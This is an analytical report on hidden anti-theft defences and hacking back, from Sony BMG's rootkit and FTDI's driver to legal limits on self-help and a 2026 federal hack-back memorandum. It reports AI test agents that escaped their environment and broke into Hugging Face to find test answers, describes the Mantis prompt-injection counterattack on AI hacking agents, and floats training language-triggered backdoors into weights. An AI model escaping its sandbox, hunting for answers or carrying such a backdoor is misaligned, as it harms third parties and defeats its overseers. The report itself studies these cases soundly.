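In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs with copy protection. Playing one on a Windows computer installed software that limited how many copies the user could make and which portable players they could use. Sony BMG shipped more than 12 million of these CDs and sold about 7 million, according to TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks*.

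*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, describes faults in two anti-copying programs. XCP hid itself from Windows in a way that let malicious software hide too. MediaMax 5.0 let someone with limited rights on a computer take full control of it. On many discs, the media player also reported what people listened to and sent them advertisements.

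Computerwoche's *Sony settles with FTC on rootkit fracas* credits the discovery to Mark Russinovich, a Windows security expert who published his investigation of XCP. Sony BMG at first denied there was a problem, according to the *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement* by EFF, the digital rights group that had pressed the company to recall the discs.

The FTC accused Sony BMG of unfair practices under a test that could also apply to a hidden defence in a model. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Buyers could not avoid the security risk because they did not know the software was there. Removing XCP caused a second injury, because it did not appear in the Windows list of installed programs and Sony BMG did not make an uninstaller readily available. Some people damaged their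 computers trying to remove it.

The January 2007 FTC settlement required Sony BMG to pay up to $150 towards each such repair, provide an uninstaller, print the restrictions on the packaging and ask for consent on screen before installing anything. The company had already settled with 39 states and California, and admitted no wrongdoing, according to BetaNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC Rootkit Case* (2007). Digital Trends reported that, a month before the FTC settlement, Sony BMG had agreed to pay $4.25 million. That is about 60 cents for each disc sold, not counting exchanges and repairs.

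The FTC objected mainly to the secrecy of Sony BMG's copy protection and the danger it posed to buyers' computers. It did not forbid copy protection, and Sony BMG could even leave behind the file that counted a customer's copies if it disclosed this beforehand and the file did not affect the computer.

The software came only on the discs, so people who downloaded the same songs illegally did not get it. A developer could make the same mistake by hiding a defence in a model it ships to customers. Every customer would have the defence on their machines, but a company that distilled the model through an ordinary account would not.

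### FTDI and the counterfeit chips

FTDI designs the FT232, a chip that lets devices with an older kind of connection communicate with a computer over USB. Manufacturers put it in hobbyists' circuit boards, test equipment and some consumer electronics. Hackaday (2014) described it as probably one of the most widely cloned chips in the world. Buyers of a finished device have no practical way to tell whether the chip inside is genuine.

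In August 2014 FTDI released new versions of its driver, the software a computer uses to communicate with the chip, and Windows Update delivered them. Genuine chips worked as before, but the driver changed a counterfeit's product ID, a number that identifies a USB device, to zero. Windows, OS X and Linux then all failed to recognise the device, according to The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014). Moving it to another computer did not help, because the change was in the device.

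In October, users of hardware forums worked out what was happening. Within days of the first widespread reports, FTDI pulled the driver and Microsoft rolled back two versions of it. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse*, FTDI described its intentions as "honourable" but acknowledged that it had worried genuine customers. One of them, the electronics retailer SparkFun, had to check about 30 products that used the chip, although it did not believe that any contained a fake.

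The chip analysts at Zeptobars (2014) argued that FTDI should pursue the suppliers of counterfeits rather than owners who could not know where each chip came from. They also worried that FTDI might be liable for deliberately damaging products it did not own. The chips were repairable, but the process was slow.

The driver seems to have identified chips correctly, leaving real ones alone and disabling counterfeits. It still hurt innocent people, because the owner of a counterfeit chip is not necessarily the counterfeiter. A perfectly accurate test for stolen weights would have the same limitation. It would protect a customer whose copy is genuine, but not a user who does not know their copy is stolen.

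Hackaday reported that FTDI had announced a replacement driver that would not communicate with counterfeit chips but would not alter them either. Owners would still be unable to use their devices on computers with the new driver, but the devices themselves would be unharmed. The replacement therefore works much like a model lock. It would also protect FTDI's sales about as well as the first driver did, since counterfeits that do not work with current software are hard to sell. The additional damage from the first driver fell mostly on people who had already paid for their devices.

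### FlightSimLabs and the password extractor

FlightSimLabs sells detailed aircraft for Microsoft Flight Simulator, some for more than $100. On 18 February 2018 a Reddit user reported that the installer for its Airbus A320 had triggered an antivirus warning. The user traced the warning to a file matching a tool called "Chrome Password Dump", which extracts saved passwords from Google's browser, according to IBTimes UK's *Flight Sim Labs*. The installer had prompted customers to turn off their antivirus software (Kotaku Australia, *Studio Accused Of Installing Malware On Customer’s PCs*, 2018), so those who did would not have seen the warning.

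The company's founder, Lefteris Kalamaras, confirmed that the file was there on purpose. He said that it ran only if someone entered a serial number that the company knew pirates were using, and that it revealed nothing about legitimate buyers (quoted in PC Gamer's *Flight Simulator expansion installed password-stealing malware as DRM*). In a later statement, reported by Tripwire, he said the target was a specific group of crackers whom the company had been trying to stop for some time. He added that the company had learned a lot about them through the tool and planned to use the information in its legal battles.

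But every copy contained the extractor, including paid copies, as Techdirt's *Game Studio Found To Install Malware DRM On Customers' Machines* emphasised. FlightSimLabs replaced the installer with one without the extractor, according to DSOGaming, and apologised.

There is no good evidence that the company took a paying customer's password. But it put customers at a risk they had not agreed to, since a bug in the serial number check, or an intruder who found the file, could have exposed their passwords. Somebody who had bought one of the pirated numbers from a dishonest reseller would have been worse off, because the installer would have treated them as a pirate.

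Piracy does not authorise a company to search the pirate's browser, so Kalamaras's defence that the targets were thieves does not justify the search. A simple beacon in the installer would have given the company less information, but with far less legal risk.

### Files destroyed by location

The node-ipc incident of 2022 was a political protest, not a defence against copying. It is relevant because a software author hid destructive code in his own product and used a simple rule to choose the victims.

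Node-ipc is a JavaScript package that lets programs exchange messages. Programmers download it from npm, a public library of shared code, and it had more than 1.1 million downloads a week according to Wiz's *CVE-2022-23812*. In March 2022 its developer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, added code to versions 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 in protest at Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The code estimated the computer's location from its internet address. If the computer appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote the user's files with a heart emoji, according to *CVE-2022-23812 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

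Many of the people at risk had never chosen node-ipc. Krasnogolovy notes in *The popular node-ipc npm package removes files on systems of developers* that other software depended on it, including a widely used tool for building websites with Vue.js. Programmers who installed that tool also got node-ipc. It is unclear how many people lost files, so the incident is better evidence of how far such code can spread than of how much damage it does.

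Location was also a poor guide to who deserved the protest. Russian programmers who opposed the war were as exposed as those who supported it, and so were foreign charities with offices in Minsk. Someone in Moscow whose internet connection ran through the Netherlands would probably have escaped.

An AI developer might want to use a similar rule, since American agencies have publicly named six Chinese companies as distillers. Weights cannot look up an internet address, but an owner could probably train a backdoor that makes the model give bad answers to questions asked in Chinese. That would also harm a pharmacist in Singapore who asked a question in Chinese through a chatbot running on the stolen weights, and it would not affect a thief who worked in English.

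### Vendors who switched off their customers' software

In business software, the alleged wrongdoers were the vendors' own customers, usually accused of not paying a bill. American lawyers use the term *electronic self-help* when a vendor disables software to enforce its rights instead of going to court.

The best-known case is that of Revlon, the cosmetics company, which hired Logisticon, a small Californian firm, to write stock control software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon complained that the software never worked properly. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that on 9 October 1990 Revlon told Logisticon it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments. Early on 16 October, Logisticon's staff connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software.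 Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reports that they gave no warning.

Both Revlon warehouses stopped for three days, and hundreds of workers went home. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) puts the delayed deliveries at $20 million, while Time reports that Revlon claimed up to $60 million. The unpaid bill was $180,000, so even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the debt. Revlon sued, and the companies settled without publishing the terms (*Revlon Settles Suit With Software House*, Los Angeles Times, 1991).

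Logisticon's president argued that a small company had no other remedy. Gitter has some sympathy with this argument, because a large customer can afford a long lawsuit and a small vendor often cannot. But he doubts that the vendor gains much, since other customers will be reluctant to hire a firm that has done this. He adds that the damage can spread through connected networks to businesses that have no dispute with the vendor.

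New York City's civil court dealt with a plainer case in *Werner, Zaroff, Slotnick, Stern & Askenazy v. Lewis* (1992). A law firm that handled insurance claims had hired a computer consultant, Lewis, to upgrade its system. He estimated $4,000 to $5,000 but charged $21,375. The firm then declined his offer of a maintenance contract. For months afterwards, Lewis telephoned the firm's data-entry clerk to ask what claim number the firm had reached. In July 1986 the program stopped at claim number 56789.

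The judge found that Lewis had hidden an instruction in the program to make it stop there, hoping the firm would hire him again to fix it. Lewis had denied this, but the judge thought 56789 was "an inherently suspicious number". The firm recovered the $7,000 it had paid another consultant, plus $18,000 in punitive damages. The judge regretted that he could not award more than the $25,000 the firm had asked for, and he called Lewis's conduct "morally culpable and seemingly criminal".

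### What disclosure in the contract changed

In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota rejected every claim over a vendor's shutdown of a customer's software. The customer, a farm equipment dealer called Farrell, had stopped paying its licence fees to the vendor, Automatic Data Processing (ADP). The licence provided that ADP owned the software and could cancel if the customer defaulted. On 30 June 1987 ADP notified Farrell that it would end its services on 8 July unless it received payment. Farrell did not pay, and ADP deactivated the software on 8 July. Farrell then paid what it owed, and ADP promptly turned the software back on.

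Farrell accused ADP of extortion, trespass and intercepting Farrell's communications, among other things. The judge rejected all these claims. ADP had only exercised a right under the contract, so its act was not wrongful, and Farrell had agreed to let ADP into its computers. Farrell could continue only with its separate complaint that the system had worked badly.

Unlike Logisticon and Lewis, ADP had a contractual right to cancel, named the date, and restored the service as soon as Farrell paid. Farrell's manager also testified that he knew the services would stop if the company did not pay. None of this required ADP to explain how the shutdown worked.

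The ruling offers little guidance on federal computer crime law, because Congress did not allow private victims to sue under the CFAA until 1994. It still helps a developer under the CFAA, since consent is a defence to a charge of unauthorised access. The seller in *North Texas* had also warned its customer, but a general threat is not consent to a time bomb hidden on an update disk.

Gitter lists two more rulings against vendors. In 1988 an Oklahoma federal court issued an injunction against a vendor that had used a "drop-dead device" without telling the customer. In 1991 a Missouri appeals court imposed punitive damages on a programmer who had used a locking device to enforce a contract.

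Without a clause in the contract, a vendor might try to rely on creditors' general right to repossess goods. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets a lender with a claim on specific goods take them back without a court order if it does not breach the peace. Courts have interpreted this condition leniently. Gitter mentions a nineteenth-century case in which the court upheld a repossession by creditors who got into a house by posing as piano tuners.

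Gitter thinks a customer would struggle to show that disabling software breaches the peace, because the rule exists to prevent violence and the parties do not meet. The customer's better argument is that it gave the vendor access to develop and test the software, so the vendor exceeded its authority by using that access to disable the software. A creditor's right of repossession is of little use against a model thief, because the thief has not borrowed anything from the developer or given the developer access to a computer.

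### Legal limits on electronic self-help

In the late 1990s, the body that drafts model laws for American states wrote the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which covers software licences. Its drafters amended it 38 times, but only Maryland and Virginia had adopted it by 2003, according to the encyclopedia article *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*.

Virginia's version, set out in the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2006), bans electronic self-help completely in mass-market transactions. In other deals, the customer must agree separately to the term that allows it, and the vendor must give notice first. Even then, the vendor may not disable the software if it has reason to know that this will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects people outside the dispute.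 For example, a vendor could not switch off a hospital's dosing software over a late payment, whatever the hospital had signed.

The Code of Virginia treats automatic restrictions more leniently, but a vendor may not use one to enforce its remedies for a breach of contract. A trial copy may therefore expire after 30 days, because it would do so whether or not the customer had done anything wrong. If a court applied these rules to a licensed AI model, a lock that ties the model to approved chips would probably be permitted. A command that shuts down a customer's copy because the developer suspects distillation would be self-help, and the developer could not use it at all against customers who had bought the model on standard mass-market terms.

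These rules apply in very few states, so for most developers they are mainly a guide to drafting contracts. A separate signature and a warning period are easy to include, and the warning gives a wrongly suspected customer time to object. But Revlon would still have sent its warehouse workers home even if it had signed such a clause.

### Where stolen weights differ

Sony BMG and FlightSimLabs endangered so many innocent people because they put the defence in every copy they sold. A defence in unreleased model weights is safer in this respect. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can put a lock or backdoor only in the stored copy, so nobody outside the company will encounter it unless someone steals the file.

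An AI developer is much less able to fix a defence that goes wrong in a stolen model. Microsoft rolled back FTDI's driver, FlightSimLabs published a clean installer, and programmers could move to a version of node-ipc without the destructive code. These remedies depend on the maker being able to reach the people affected, or on those people knowing whose product they have. A thief does not install the developer's updates, and a small firm using a renamed copy of a stolen model will not know that the developer's warning applies to it. Court orders can remove some copies from the internet, but not those on private machines.

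Hidden behaviour is also harder to find in weights than in ordinary software. Russinovich had a program to examine, and an antivirus scanner recognised the password extractor because it was a known tool. Weights are only numbers, and further training may not remove a backdoor, as in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The public took about two months to understand what FTDI's driver did, but a backdoor that makes a model slightly worse at one subject might go unnoticed for as long as people use the model.

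Most of the damage in these cases was also obvious to the victims. The law firm knew that its program had stopped, and Revlon knew that its lorries were not leaving, so they could hire a consultant or call a lawyer the same day. Sony BMG's security holes were the exception, and buyers learned of them only because a specialist examined the software. Like those buyers, someone who gets a wrong answer from poisoned weights may not know that anything is wrong, and they may act on the answer before anyone discovers the error.

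## Acting against the thief's systems

A developer that locates its stolen weights may want to log in to the machine that holds them and delete the copy, knock the server offline, or turn the attacker's AI agent against the attacker. Computer crime law leaves a private company very little room to do any of this without the consent of the machine's owner, and the developer often does not know who that is. The lawful alternatives are slower and go through a hosting company, a judge or, since August 2026, a federal program for approved contractors.

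### Deleting the copy or disrupting the server

To delete a stolen copy, the developer first has to find it. A beacon might reveal its address, or a security firm might come across the file. The developer then has to get into the machine through a security flaw or with a password it isn't authorized to use, which is probably how the thief got the weights.

Deleting a stolen copy achieves little if the thief has others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a thief keeps five copies and the developer has an independent 80% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Deleting one copy also alerts the thief to the search and may destroy the records that would have identified them.

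A cruder option is to disrupt the server, either by flooding it with traffic or by shutting down the program that runs the model. A rented machine often serves many customers, and a flood of traffic would slow service for all of them. After either attack, the thief can start another copy of the model on another rented machine.

The developer can ask the hosting company to act instead. The host controls the machine, and its terms of service almost certainly forbid running stolen property on it, so it can suspend the customer without hacking anybody. American agencies use the same arrangement against fraud. According to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026), a federal centre launched in November passes intelligence to companies, which can block payments, take down web domains and ban accounts under their own terms of service. The agencies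 handle prosecutions and court-authorised seizures themselves.

Asking a host to remove stolen weights works only if the host cooperates. When a Meta language model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to sites that offered the weights or tools for downloading them. People kept sharing the weights through file-sharing networks, which have no host to ask. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since no human wrote them.

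### Planting text for an attacking AI agent

An intruder may now be an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. Unlike a human intruder, an agent may follow instructions in the text it reads. Criminals exploit this weakness in other people's agents by planting instructions in text the agents will read, a technique known as *prompt injection*.

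Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used it for defence. Their system, Mantis, works as follows:

1. The defender runs a decoy service with an obvious weakness on the same machine as the real services.
2. Mantis waits until a visitor exploits the weakness, which is good evidence that the visitor is hostile.
3. The decoy's next reply includes instructions that do not show on a person's screen but are in the text that an agent reads.
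4. The instructions either send the agent into a *tarpit*, where it wastes its time, or persuade it to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine it is working from.

The tarpit is a fake file store that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them. None of the agents that entered it turned back. Long lists of folders also make the attack more expensive, because the attacker usually pays for every word the model reads.

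The researchers tested three publicly available attack programs, mostly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines that contained a known flaw, running each set-up ten times. Without Mantis, the programs took over the machine in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in under 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95%. Most of its failures occurred when a program made a mistake while attacking the decoy, gave up and moved on to the real service.

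All three test machines came from the "very easy" category of a training site. Pasquini and colleagues chose them because a simple flaw gives the defence the least time to work, and because the agents struggled with anything harder. This was a fair choice in 2024, but agents are now far more capable, and AI companies have trained their models to resist planted instructions. The researchers accept that Mantis depends on models remaining susceptible. The 95% success rate shows that Mantis worked against the agents of 2024, but it is a poor guide to how often it would work today.

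A tarpit runs on the defender's own machine, so legally it is much like a honeypot. It can still harm a third party, because some attackers run AI on hijacked accounts and the account's owner gets the bill. A developer can avoid this by having the tarpit send short replies slowly, which delays the attacker without running up the bill.

Taking control of the attacker's machine is hacking back in the full sense. The attacker's agent agreed to run the command, but it cannot consent for the computer's owner. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems and ran every test in isolation. They also point out that a careful attacker will run the agent in a sealed environment, where control of the machine gains the defender little.

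A milder message might tell the agent that it is inside a real company's network and ask it to stop and tell its operator. A defender shouldn't rely on the agent to obey, but sending the message takes almost no effort and damages no computer.

### Why attribution fails

*Attribution* means working out who is behind an attack. The victim's logs show the address of the last machine the attack passed through, and attackers choose that machine so that it won't identify them. It may be a hijacked server or somebody's home internet connection.

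Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these traces was forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows that attribution can fail even when nobody plants false clues. The intruders took credentials, private data and source code rather than model weights, but a developer whose weights had been stolen would have faced the same questions about attribution.

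Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered the agent, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* describes days of speculation about an "external AI agent".

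On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face recovered evidence of about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Cameron's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. He was right, but several laboratories in more than one country would have fitted that description.

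According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two companies identified the culprit only by comparing their findings. On 17 July OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by the company's own test agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

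At the time, that server name could equally have meant that a criminal had hijacked a server at OpenAI and was attacking from there. Hugging Face could not have ruled this out from its own logs, though the name looks like a decisive clue in hindsight.

### Whom a counterattack would have struck

If Hugging Face had counterattacked every machine and account the agents were using, most of its targets would have belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

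| What the agents used | Whose it was | Likely effect of wiping or disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| An application on the cloud platform Modal, as a base for the attack | A customer of Modal | The customer loses the application, and Hugging Face loses the logs it later used to reconstruct the attack |
| A storage account with a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | A user whose login details were already public | The user loses files, and OpenAI loses the evidence that connected the two investigations |
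| Hugging Face accounts, to publish booby-trapped datasets | Hugging Face users who had exposed their passwords | Hugging Face harms its own users |
| Public websites that share text or take screenshots | The companies that run them | Other users lose the service |
| A server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI | The agents probably lose their way out to the internet, and unrelated research stops |

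Only the last of these would have reached the source, OpenAI, which had not intended the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue's view that there was "no malicious intent". The agents were also fairly careful. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a test mode that changes nothing, so a counterattack that wiped disks might have done more damage than the attack.

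To stop the attack, a counterattack would also have had to come before the attacker was identified. According to Hugging Face, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and nobody knew who was responsible until 20 July. A developer will seldom be able to wait for reliable attribution and still strike back while it is useful.

Whoever runs the target could also misjudge what kind of event this is. Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that it did, it might have attacked a Chinese laboratory over an American experiment. Cameron adds that a victim's duties to notify regulators, clients and insurers often depend on who the attacker was, and may fall due before anyone knows.

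Hugging Face did reach beyond its own network in one respect, retrieving some of the agent's logs from the application on Modal during what its timeline calls a "counter-intervention". The published extract does not explain how it did this, or whether the customer or Modal had agreed. The boundary was unclear in any case, because the agents had used stolen credentials to join that application to Hugging Face's private network. Retrieving the logs was ordinary investigation if the owner consented. If not, it would raise the question of unauthorised access, although few people would want to see a victim prosecuted for it.

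### Court orders and takedowns

A company that wants to disable a criminal's servers can sue. It usually doesn't know the defendants' names, so it sues unnamed people. It asks a judge for a temporary order without telling them, since a warning would let them move. The order directs the companies that run the servers or web addresses to switch them off or hand them over, so the victim doesn't have to break into anything.

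In October 2020, Microsoft acted against Trickbot, a criminal network of more than a million infected computers. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft and its partners disable the servers that sent the network its instructions. Microsoft identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were victims' internet-connected devices, which the gang had infected and was using as servers. The gang tried to bring 59 more servers into use, and Microsoft disabled all but one. The operation badly damaged Trickbot, but the gang rebuilt parts of it and continued for more than a year.

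In January 2026, Google used a court order against IPIDEA, a business that sold access to other people's internet connections. Owners of phones and computers had installed apps containing IPIDEA's code, often without knowing it, and its customers could then make their traffic appear to come from those homes. Anyone who counterattacked an IPIDEA address would therefore have hit a household. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 550 hacking groups using these connections in a single week. Google had the web domains that controlled the network taken down, and its Play Protect security service warned Android users and removed apps known to contain IPIDEA's code. Google estimated that these actions together removed millions of devices from the network.

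Action authorised by a court can still harm innocent people. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of 22 web domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service gives a home computer a fixed name on the internet. Criminals used some of those names to control infected machines, but many more belonged to people who ran websites or checked their security cameras from work. Microsoft planned to block only the criminals' traffic, but its servers could not handle the load, and by No-IP's estimate about 1.8 million customers lost service, some for days. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains and settled within two weeks.

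The judge in that case had heard only from Microsoft. A phone call to No-IP might have got the same names blocked without an outage, so a developer has good reason to approach the host before going to court. A court order still has safeguards that hacking back lacks. No-IP could go to the judge, and the federal rules normally require the party asking for a temporary order to put up money to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains.

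Only the government can get a warrant to go into the machines. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program that Chinese hackers used, from about 4,258 American computers whose owners had not known it was there. This is the nearest lawful precedent for removing stolen weights from a hijacked server. Removing PlugX was easier than removing weights would be, because PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI's strategy of September 2026 provides for court-authorised tools that remotely collect data from computers and disrupt them, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. In the strategy, the FBI also promises to warn organisations that hackers have compromised, and a warning is often what a hijacked machine's owner most needs.

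Seizures rarely stop a capable state-backed group for good. In October 2026 the FBI seized seven domains used by hackers working for the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group. Zhang (2026), in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*, notes that two years earlier the FBI had dismantled a network of more than 200,000 devices linked to the same company, but that some of its tools had stayed online.

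For stolen weights, these routes work best against someone who sells the model to the public, because a business needs a web address, a host and a way to take payments. They are much less effective against a thief who runs the model privately. An American order also does not bind a host in another country.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a program in which approved American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Headlines such as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) give the impression that victims may now counterattack, but the text allows much less. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber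 Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, compare the program to ordinary defence contracting and expect most participants to be defence contractors and specialist hacking firms.

A developer whose weights were stolen would normally supply information and leave the hacking to others:

1. The developer makes an agreement with a participating company and gives it evidence from its own business, such as the address of a server that holds the weights.
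2. The participating company proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, which runs the program.
3. Officials check that the operation would not interfere with the work of other agencies, including the intelligence services.
4. The program's two directors, one from each department, review the proposal and give written approval and direction.
5. The company acts under federal supervision and reports what it did.

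The program covers secretly entering a computer to collect information, which would include searching a suspect server for the weights, and disrupting or destroying systems or the data on them, which would include deleting the weights. The directors may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not settle whether someone more senior could approve such an operation.

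The departments may require a participating company to keep at least $1 million in a bond or escrow account, which it loses if it breaks its contract with the government. The memorandum does not set any of that money aside for people whose computers the company damages by mistake, so a hospital that lost its records, for example, would have to sue.

Under the stop rule, a company that finds it has gone beyond what the directors approved must stop the operation, limit the data it keeps, and notify the centre immediately. The rule's examples are unintentionally targeting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls. The rule protects foreign bystanders less clearly. If the directors have approved an operation against a server in Frankfurt that turns out to belong to a clinic, none of the examples applies, and the company would have to argue from the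 general wording.

The rule also works only if the company discovers its mistake. In the Hugging Face case, it would have forbidden an attack on OpenAI, an American company, but only after someone knew that the server name in the logs led to the real culprit.

### Immunity, foreign law and the missing procedures

The program relies on the CFAA's exception for authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exception covers a private company working for an agency. Government contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but the Supreme Court recently held, in a case against the contractor Fluor, that this immunity does not cover conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. A participating company is therefore most exposed to liability when an operation goes wrong. Weinstein,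 Podair and Saini (2026) raise the same doubt in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

AI agents make this worse. If a participating company's agent went beyond the approved targets, as OpenAI's models went beyond their test, that conduct would be outside the government's supervision.

American approval also has no force abroad, so a contractor's employees could face charges in the country where the server is located and would have to consider that risk when they travel. The memorandum requires the program to respect the international obligations of the United States, but it does not address foreign hacking laws, insurance, or whether the government will cover a contractor's losses.

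The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, which the government does not appear to have published. On 21 October Weinstein and colleagues still wrote that the center had been told to build the program. The procedures may exist unpublished, since the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them and parts of them must follow a classified annex. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already warned that the missing details would determine whether the effort succeeded. The directors owe the White House a first progress report by 8 February 2027.

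### Whether theft by a state-linked group would qualify

The program covers foreign groups that commit computer-related crimes against Americans. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or operate *wholly* under its direction. Officials must assume a group is not state-run unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

Applied to the thieves in this report, the definition gives mixed results:

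- **An extortion gang.** A foreign gang that steals a drug company's model and threatens to publish it qualifies easily.
- **An intelligence service or military unit.** It doesn't qualify if the evidence of who it is is clear.
- **A contractor for a foreign government.** Integrity Technology Group is a profit-making company with Chinese government contracts. The US Treasury has accused hackers working for it of acting at the Chinese government's direction. It might still qualify if some of its hacking is on its own account, because of the word "wholly".
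- **A foreign AI company that distils a model.** American agencies think that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but knowledge is not direction. The harder question is whether the distillation was a crime or only a breach of the provider's terms.
- **An American insider or an American company's runaway model.** Neither is a foreign group.

The presumption makes the program less likely to cover a theft of weights the better the evidence that a state did it, although states are the thieves that developers of leading models have most reason to fear. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may be meant to let the program reach government proxies whose links to the state are hard to prove. That may be good policy against criminal proxies, but it also lets officials approve an operation against a foreign government's hackers because they do not know who the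 hackers are.

A group that qualifies may still be left alone, because the procedures must take account of the government's other interests. For example, an intelligence agency that is secretly monitoring the thief's server will not want a contractor to wipe it.

### The argument over private hack back

American lawyers have long argued about hacking back. In a 2012 exchange, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, maintained that the CFAA was less clear than most lawyers assumed. He argued that a company that follows its stolen files to a thief's server still has rights in those files, which might give it some authority to retrieve them. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, replied that the statute protects computers, so authority has to come from whoever controls the computer. Kerr's reading fits the wording better. Eugene Volokh, another law professor,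 thought courts might apply the traditional defence of property to computer crimes even though Congress had not mentioned it. The victim would still have to show that the force was necessary.

Baker's practical case is stronger than his legal one. The police cannot investigate most intrusions, and the victim has the best evidence and the most reason to use it. Hackers also carelessly reuse addresses, passwords and tools in ways that give them away. The favourite example is Google's response to Chinese hackers who broke into its network in 2009. According to press reports, Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that the hackers were using and found evidence of attacks on more than 30 other companies. Nobody prosecuted Google, and the other victims learned that they had been hacked.

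Kerr's 2005 article *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* makes the best argument against legally allowing victims to hit back. An attacker who wanted to harm one company could attack a second while posing as the first, prompting the second to retaliate against the first. AI agents make this easier because an agent can run thousands of commands through strangers' accounts over a weekend. The Hugging Face agents unintentionally misled their victim in this way.

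Supporters have tried to meet the objection by limiting who may act and what they may do. In a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin argued that the United States should let victims counterattack through government-approved security firms. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves sponsored in 2017 and 2019, would have given victims a defence to criminal charges if they told the FBI first. The bill ruled out destroying information that did not belong to the victim on another person's computer, which implies that a developer could have deleted its own weights. But it did not protect victims from civil lawsuits, and it ruled out intruding into an intermediary's computer, where stolen weights may well be. Congress never passed it.

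The memorandum adopts the Rabkins' idea of approved firms but keeps the decisions with the government. It argues that the government has made too little use of private companies' skill and speed. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* objects that attribution is still weak and that companies worry about liability. It quotes Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who fears that the security data that companies now share to block attacks could end up guiding operations that destroy systems. If this happened, companies might share less, leaving developers with less information for finding stolen weights.

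If a rule let victims act on their own judgement, a Chinese AI company that believed an American laboratory had copied its model could also claim the right to enter American servers, and American developers would have little ground for complaint.

The argument for hacking back is most convincing when the victim only looks at the thief's systems and changes nothing. Google's discovery of the other victims and Hugging Face's recovery of the agent's logs both produced information that helped people, but there is no example of a company getting its secrets back by deleting them from a thief's machine. A developer can often get such information lawfully by contacting the owner of the hijacked machine, who usually has as much reason as the developer to remove the thief.

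## Deciding which defence to deploy: a worked assessment

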